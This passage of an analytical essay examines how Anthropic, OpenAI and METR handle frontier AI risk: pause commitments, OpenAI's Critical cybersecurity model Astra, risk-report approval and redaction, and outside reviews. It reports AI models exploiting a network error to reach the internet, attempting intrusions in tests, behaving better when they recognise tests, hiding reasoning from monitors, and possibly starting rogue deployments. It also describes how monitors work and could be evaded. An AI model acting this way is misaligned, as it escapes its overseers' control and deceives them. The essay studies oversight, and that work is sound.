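Anthropic's argument could hold in principle, but only if a lone pause made other developers considerably more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 3, for a total of about 4. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to 3. The pause would raise the overall risk only if the rival's contribution rose above 4 points, an increase of more than a third. If each company added 2 points, the rival's contribution would have to more than double.

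A pause could have some of this effect, because customers and researchers might move to the rival, and governments might listen less to a company that no longer had a leading model. But the company's safety research would decline slowly. A company that stops training new models can still study the ones it has, and these remain useful until they fall well behind the leading models.

The example also shows that the argument works best for a company that is already much safer than its competitors. But the old pledge applied only when Anthropic could not reduce its own risk to an acceptable level, and it would then have had less reason to consider itself the careful developer. It might still have been safer than its competitors, but it would have been making that judgment itself, with a strong commercial interest in the answer.

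The length of the pause matters even more, and there is some recent evidence on it. OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but released a stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On 30 November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

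Both companies remained competitive during this period. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This supports Anthropic's point that a company that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage, but a leading company could evidently bear that disadvantage for a few weeks.

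These pauses are much weaker evidence about the effects of an open-ended pause. If Anthropic had to stop until it could reliably keep the most capable states out of its systems, it might stop for years, and competitors would overtake it. Amodei still calls halting AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants the law to bar all companies, including Anthropic's competitors, from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless safety has improved correspondingly.

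The collective action argument is therefore a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but it doesn't rule out promising a short one. Anthropic could, for example, have committed to stop for up to three months after crossing the threshold while it strengthened its safeguards, whether or not it was ahead. Its first competitor scenario comes close to this, but only when Anthropic has a clear lead. Its November delay shows that it was willing to wait without such a lead.

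### OpenAI reaches Critical in cybersecurity

No developer has publicly declared a model Critical for self-improvement, but OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how it handled Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity. A model meets that level if it can, without a person guiding each step, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

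| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
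| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, while some Astra training continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI ordered its two-week pause, the best-known part of its response, because of the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part. The warning about Astra itself led to narrower measures. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Only activities that fell short of the new rules had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

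OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra. It can defend this under its framework, because it had not yet declared the model Critical in August, and by the time it did, it had judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI was right to act on a warning before the evidence was conclusive. But the order of events also shows a weakness in the rule, since a company will never have to halt if it declares a threshold crossed only once its safeguards are ready.

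OpenAI's safeguards were substantial. The company says detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the activity. Even if OpenAI meets these targets, an agent could act for up to an hour before being paused, and could do a lot of damage in that time. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

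OpenAI also trained Astra to behave better. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. About one forbidden request in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI relied on its other filters and initially gave the most advanced functions only to a small group of testers. Everyone else got a restricted version of Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable broadly deployed model.

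The new controls on training failed on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its large run, when a research model in training exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Together, the incidents led to longer and broader stoppages than the Critical finding did.

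### What would be different for AI research?

OpenAI could release a Critical cybersecurity model because it could separate the dangerous use from other uses. Most customers don't need the ability to attack hardened systems, and the few who do can apply for access. Automated AI research is much harder to handle this way because the main user is the developer, so refusing research requests from the public would not reduce the risk inside the company.

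Restricting its own researchers would also disrupt OpenAI's work far more. In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or in a separate question 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. If those answers are even roughly right, OpenAI would face the most pressure to find its safeguards sufficient at the threshold where a halt would be most disruptive.

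OpenAI issued its warning about Astra after a few days of evaluations, and by September the model had produced working attacks that experts could examine. A sustained speed-up in research, by contrast, takes months to establish. This gives the company more time to prepare, but also lets it reasonably say for longer that it isn't sure.

Monitoring is also less likely to catch sabotaged research than stolen passwords or unauthorised connections, because sabotaged research can pass for ordinary work. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so some of the evidence that a research model is safe would come from systems much like it. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic advises developers to treat such evidence as suspect. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to hold up against a model found to undermine them, but it doesn't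 yet specify which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical threshold.

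## How is a risk report written, approved and published?

Anthropic writes and approves its own risk reports. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a report is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board of directors normally hears about the decision afterwards, and has to agree only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies are already creating.

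### Which models, and on what date?

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as they stood on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date in July 2026 so that staff could write a thorough report without incorporating last-minute changes. The first report after this change used the full 30 days, coming out on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

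Thezvi comments that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Claude Opus 5 came out during the delay, so the report didn't cover a model that customers were already using.

The delay can be much longer for anything that happens just after a coverage date. Anthropic's next report is due by 14 February 2027. If the company waits until then, a change it made on 16 July 2026 could go unreported for almost seven months.

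Every report covers all the models that Anthropic has released. An internal model has to be included only if Anthropic determines that it could pose risks from sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. If a model writes most of the company's code under supervision, its inclusion depends on whether Anthropic considers the increase in risk significant.

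Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Those 30 days start when Anthropic concludes that the model is riskier, which may be long after staff begin using it. If staff start using the model on 1 March and Anthropic reaches that conclusion on 20 April, the analysis is due on 20 May, 80 days after use began. This is a weakness for automated research, because staff could have used the model throughout those 80 days to help build its successor.

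The two rules for internal models also use different points of comparison. Anthropic compares a model with those in an earlier risk report to decide whether it belongs in the next one. It compares the model with everything it has analysed publicly, including in system cards, to decide whether a 30-day update is required. Suppose risk could be scored, and the riskiest model in the last report scored 100. A model in a later system card scored 115, and one that staff now use scores 130. If "significantly" means at least 25%, the new model doesn't require a 30-day update, because it is only 13% above the one in the system card. But it belongs in the next risk report, because it is 30% above the riskiest model in the last one. A series of modest increases in risk can therefore delay disclosure by months.

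Anthropic's system cards fill part of the gap. The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 updated the company's judgements on biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. But thezvi calls such judgements "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He says Anthropic sees that a new model is moderately better than the last, then decides whether that is enough to cross a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but not on automated research.

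### What the report has to contain

For each danger, Anthropic has to explain how harm could occur, what its tests show, which safeguards it uses and how well they work. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether it has crossed any thresholds and is meeting its own recommendations for the industry. Finally, it gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risk.

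The company doesn't have to put numbers on any of this, although it says on its policy page that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

Anthropic also weighed risks against benefits only briefly in the first report, in February 2026. It spent about four pages on the benefits of being a leading AI company and less than a page on the overall risk and whether the benefits justified it. In the summary, Anthropic argues that continued development passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and the company can do useful things by staying in business. That argument is reasonable as long as the risks are low, but it would need far more support if they weren't, since the public bears much of the risk and Anthropic gets much of the revenue.

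In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary lapses, and any safety goals it missed. It must review whether its earlier decisions to start using riskier internal models still seem reasonable.

The August report shows why looking back is worthwhile. According to The Next Web, it disclosed that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which listed real-time filters among its protections. A company that only described each new model at release might never have had to return to the subject. Still, the disclosure came about four months after the gap closed. The 30-day rule would not have required earlier disclosure, because it applies to riskier models,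 not weaker safeguards.

### From draft to approval

Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write the draft. Other employees then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that helps select the board.

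The writers of an Anthropic risk report must send the directors the internal criticism along with the report. This is a good rule because it lets directors see which objections the writers rejected. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the criticism, though, so outside readers can't tell whether the company's own experts disagreed.

In August Anthropic included about two pages of review by Claude in its risk report's section on misaligned models. Claude may well be good at spotting errors in a long technical argument, but its approval is poor evidence that it is safe, because a model with dangerous goals would also have a reason to approve.

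The larger problem is that the chief executive and the RSO judge their own decisions. The RSO also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, and the chief executive runs the company that profits from them. Reports follow a regular schedule, so Anthropic can train a model and use it internally months before the next report is due.

Mathur reports that Dario Amodei has since called for a stricter rule across the industry, which would legally require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, as the August report describes, but its policy doesn't require it to publish a risk report at that stage.

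### When the board has to agree

The rules change when Anthropic relies on a comparison with its competitors. In its February report, Anthropic defined marginal risk as the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk is high but justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal risk is low, it must add to the report. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the report.

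Suppose a new Claude model could help a small group make a biological weapon, but its filters and account checks work so well that Anthropic puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 a year. Suppose also that Anthropic would consider the release safe whatever other companies did. The chief executive and the RSO can then approve the release by themselves.

Now suppose someone finds a way past the filters and Anthropic can't block it. The company puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 200 a year, which it considers high. But two competitors already sell equally capable models with no filters, and most attackers would use those. Anthropic estimates that withdrawing Claude would reduce the overall risk by only one in 20,000, so it wants to keep selling the model. This decision would need approval from the board and the LTBT.

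The distinction matters because every company can make the second argument at the same time. If five developers sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing any one of them changes little, because attackers can use the other four. Each developer can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the total danger has not fallen. Anthropic also sees its rivals' safeguards mostly from the outside and has a commercial reason to think poorly of them. People further from the daily competition should therefore have to agree before the company relies on this argument.

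The rule is weaker in borderline cases because Anthropic doesn't define when a comparison with competitors plays a "major role", and the RSO's duties include interpreting the policy. If a report describes the risk as "moderate", lists several benefits, and adds that competitors are no safer, the RSO could decide whether the RSO and the chief executive need anyone else's approval. A better test would be to delete every sentence about competitors and treat the comparison as playing a major role if the argument for going ahead no longer works.

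### What Anthropic can leave out

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each report. It lists four reasons for removing material: to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public and protect people's privacy. The company can also remove material for other reasons, but it promises to keep redactions to a minimum.

Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in the public version. It also aims to give a short reason for each, although it warns that many reasons will be very general. It was already disclosing redactions in February, when it withheld an entire appendix, including the title, and marked the gap in the table of contents. Marking a gap lets readers know that something is missing, so they can ask about it.

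The same July revision reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full text. Anthropic used to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it has to share the full text with at least 200 employees, while regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some facts may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely, especially as the company grows.

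It is reasonable to limit how many people can read a report on automated research, because it may describe methods that would help a competitor, and a secret known to thousands of people is unlikely to last. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also call for more limits on what insiders can access.

But Anthropic also counts on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and only those who have read the full text can do this properly. At a company with 4,000 staff, 200 people would be one in 20. The policy doesn't specify who chooses them. A group drawn from many teams could be an effective check, much more so than one made up mostly of managers and the people who wrote the report.

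A report can also be hard to check when nothing has been blacked out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to judge in that part of the February report. Yet Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Counting the black bars would have made the section look completely open. (Outside reviewers can see more than the public, under rules of their own.)

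### How the format developed

The risk report grew out of two earlier kinds of document. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced "Capability Reports" and "Safeguard Reports", which were meant to give its decision-makers a fuller picture of the evidence. A year later it published a pilot report on sabotage, which combined what its models might do and what would stop them in a single argument.

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) focused on the risk as of early summer. It relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August, when it sent the main draft to reviewers, and published the report in October. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team and METR both read the redacted passages, and Anthropic asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. Version 3.4 calls for "comprehensive internal feedback" but doesn't assign this to a particular team.

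The pilot also had a stricter rule for business secrets. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive text only if the public benefit of publishing it didn't justify the cost. The current policy lists intellectual property as a reason to redact without requiring that comparison, and leaves that judgment to outside reviewers. Anthropic is now more open about the existence of redactions, but it also has more freedom to make them.

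Anthropic published its second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026, as it had promised after Opus 4.5. The *Sabotage Risk Report* kept the pilot's rule on redactions but dealt mainly with one model, and was timed to follow that model's launch. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy extended the reports to cover other dangers and the whole company, and put them on a regular schedule instead of tying them to a launch.

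Anthropic's first full risk report still reflected its origins, with 45 of its slightly more than 100 pages on sabotage and five on automated research. In the August report, the section on misaligned models, which replaced the one on sabotage, ran to more than 65 pages.

Anthropic had good reason to cover automated research more briefly than sabotage. For automated research, it only had to argue that its models weren't capable enough. Sabotage needed a longer argument because the models already had the access and some of the skills, so the company had to explain why each way they might cause harm was unlikely. Anthropic has since announced that it has met its threshold for automated research, partly because of what it expects from future models, so the short argument will be harder to repeat. The next report should explain what will protect people if those models do double the pace of progress.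 Zinner notes that Anthropic is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies and has promised further reports.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI reports mainly through system cards. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff send reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone they appoint decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The public sees the system card, which may summarise or leave out sensitive details. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice.

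Google DeepMind publishes a model card with each major model. In November 2025, it also published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro compared with the thresholds in its framework. An internal governance body has to find the company's safety case adequate before general release. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team decided whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta published its safety findings mainly in model cards and research papers.

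| Company | Main public documents | When they appear | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report on the whole company, plus a system card for each model | Every three to six months, and at release | Chief executive and RSO for the risk report, with the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | System card | At major releases | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
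| Google DeepMind (2025) | Model card, with a framework report for Gemini 3 Pro | Around release | Internal governance body |
| Meta (2025) | Model cards and research papers | Around release | Leadership team |

At all four companies, the people who approve a release normally work for the company that wants to make it. How well this works depends largely on whether they take the job seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch reports, including the one for Astra, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that people need to look past specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. This is one person's account, but he had inside knowledge of OpenAI's reporting process. Thezvi adds that determined people can game any set of rules, which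 also applies to Anthropic's longer list of procedures.

A company-wide report is still a clear improvement on system cards alone. It covers models that the company never releases, and it makes gradual change easier to see. If each of five new models is 20% riskier than the one before, every system card can fairly describe a small increase, but the fifth model is about two and a half times as risky as the starting point. A report comparing the latest model with the one from a year ago would show the total increase.

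System cards have one advantage over risk reports because they are due when the company is deciding whether to launch a model. If the card isn't ready, the company has to either delay the launch or release the model without it. A late risk report would break Anthropic's policy, but it wouldn't delay any particular model.

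## Who reviews risk reports from outside, and what have they found?

Most of the outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come from METR. It has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low or very low, but it has often criticised Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have required any of these reviews. The company agreed to them voluntarily, and until autumn 2026 it had a lot of control over what METR could publish.

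### When Anthropic must get a review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this condition. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Until November 2026, Anthropic always concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, so the rule never applied.

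The 10 November announcement may not have changed this, because Anthropic didn't name any current model that had crossed the threshold. Read literally, the rule might therefore not apply to the next risk report. That would be hard to defend, because the same policy lists risk reports "subject to external review" among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, without any condition about redactions.

The condition about redactions also doesn't cover material that Anthropic never included in a report. If a report relies on unpublished evidence, as the February section on automated research did, readers could be unable to check the argument even if the report isn't "significantly redacted".

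The LTBT can fill these gaps because, since 29 April 2026, it has been able to request a review of any risk report, or part of one, regardless of the models' capabilities. According to thezvi, it had not done so for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. No later request seems to have become public, though the LTBT can also ask for a private review. Anthropic arranged outside reviewers for the three main sections anyway. METR reviewed the sections on misaligned models and automated research, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons.

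### Who can be a reviewer, and what do they see?

Anthropic wants reviewers who understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Reviewers also need reasons to be candid, so the policy rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the LTBT's approval.

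The word "entirely" sets a low standard, which METR easily meets on funding. It accepts no payment for this work and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, and it would have much less to report if companies stopped giving it access.

Reviewers get the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They receive it within a week of when the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have normally approved the report, so a critical review can't stop the decision, though it can embarrass the company. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report.

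The policy guarantees reviewers access only to the report. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering questions, but reviewers who want to see the data behind a claim have to ask for it.

Reviewers must assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They must also explain any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They must judge whether Anthropic's reasons for redactions are convincing, whether it gave the public's interest enough weight, and whether any redacted material affects their disagreements. Reviewers can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

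### The February survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the five pages on automated research in the February 2026 report. Anthropic based its argument that the risk was very low mainly on its survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

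That was inaccurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question. METR pointed out in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people thought a replacement unlikely and one hadn't said.

The miscount matters less than the follow-up conversations. Nearly a third of the sample first gave a more worrying answer, so the headline result depends on what those people said later. They may well have misunderstood the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so if others misread the question and answered too low, their mistakes stayed in the results.

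Even a carefully considered "unlikely" was not very informative, because it was the lowest option and covered every probability from 0 to 50%. The results would have been the same whether all 16 people saw a 40% chance or a 1% chance that the model could soon replace a colleague, so they could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

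The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Staff read in its first line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level "out or in", and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought a replacement likely, a random sample of 16 would have had about a one in 20 chance of including none of them.

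METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. By October, Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled while people were still in charge of the research, which supported METR's point. METR thought Anthropic was probably correct to assume that the danger would appear in AI research before other fields, but it wanted a further argument for this.

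METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had its own test results, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original report.

This result is uncomfortable for Anthropic, because much of the evidence that persuaded METR didn't exist when the company made its judgement in February. Public use can't provide evidence until a model is released, and it never will if a company keeps the model for its own research, as Anthropic does with Model 2.

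METR published two versions of the review and recommends the original. The original assesses the report as Anthropic wrote it, while the updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey count and add the missing word "modest" to its description of the question. Publishing both was sensible, because otherwise Anthropic could have corrected the report without readers knowing about the mistake.

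### Why METR distrusts self-reports

METR doubted that staff could judge the model accurately, partly because of its own experiments on how AI affects programmers. In the best-known one, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI for each task, so it could compare the time people actually took with the time they thought AI had saved.

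Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

This doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. The tools date from early 2025, and the developers knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most people would. METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The early data pointed towards a speed-up, but in February 2026 METR called them too unreliable to show its size and said it would change the experiment's design.

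The experiment is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's survey made the model look too weak. The developers in the trial overestimated AI, and if Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was even further from replacing a researcher than they thought. The framing of the questions and the one-sided follow-up are better reasons to suspect that the survey understated the risk. METR was also especially sceptical that people who hadn't used a model much could predict what it could do with better tools.

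METR assessed self-reports again in the autumn, when Anthropic's staff estimated a productivity gain of up to 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. METR thus distrusted staff estimates both when they made AI look powerful and when they made it look weak.

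### Nine weeks and a veto

METR reviewed the February section under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, but it could have vetoed the whole review. METR accepted this veto power for a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have asked what had happened to the review. But the possibility of a veto still gives a reviewer who wants the work published a reason to soften sentences that might provoke one, and readers can't tell whether this happened.

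The review also took nine weeks, about twice the 30 days in Anthropic's policy. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. METR broke no rule, because the policy did not require this review.

The delay still made the review less useful. In April, before the public got METR's independent opinion on the risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that METR's conclusions explicitly exclude.

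Reviews of the August report took even longer. METR's review of the section on misaligned models appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the report. Its review of the section on automated research came on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the date the report described. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

METR can work faster, and published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 12 March, about a month after the report came out. But a more thorough investigation takes longer, and models are changing quickly. If a company finishes a stronger model every two months, a review published four months after the date it covers is already two models behind.

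### METR's other reviews

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a critical review by Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

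METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It mainly disagreed with the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on bad goals without needing to write out any reasoning that a monitor could read, though it considered this unlikely in practice.

METR reviewed drafts, so Anthropic could improve the report before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had made changes. METR found the redactions reasonable. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some withheld information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic added a description to the public report.

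In its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak. Its main concern was that the model might have recognised some alignment tests and behaved better in them. METR had also noticed minor misbehaviour that the tests missed, which suggested that the tests might have missed more. As with the February report, METR said it was more confident because customers had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

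The review of automated research in the August report is the clearest example of what access can add. As Zinner recounts, Anthropic's public text said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. The public statement was true, but many readers would have assumed a larger margin. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

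This review was part of a wider investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR got much more information than it had expected, though its access wasn't unrestricted. Infobae reports METR's overall estimate that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

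Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the danger that METR was studying. Withholding the details also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, so it helps that METR could say there were redactions and list, in general terms, the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

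METR also does more limited testing of models before release. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access and used five difficult tasks. It assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic could review and edit the text, but METR approved the final version. METR said it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold, so a mention of METR in a system card doesn't mean that METR endorses the finding on the threshold.

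### One assessment of four companies

A review of a company's own report can easily miss a danger that the company didn't think to discuss. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead chose the question, asking Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

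Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. In May, METR published a report combining the findings.

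METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to become more serious within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

The companies couldn't veto the public report, and they got a draft a week before planned publication for information only. But any of them could have left without publicity before approving the use of its private information, which makes the results less reassuring. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst safeguards had left, the public would have seen a report on only the other four. There is no evidence that this happened, but under the rules it could have happened without the public knowing.

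METR was unusually frank about the other compromises. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions because it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable for a first attempt, but a customer or legislator would want those comparisons.

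### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic had partly kept its promise by 15 October, when Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

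The METR team can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and it normally can't see the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it can share them after internal approval if the need is serious enough. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

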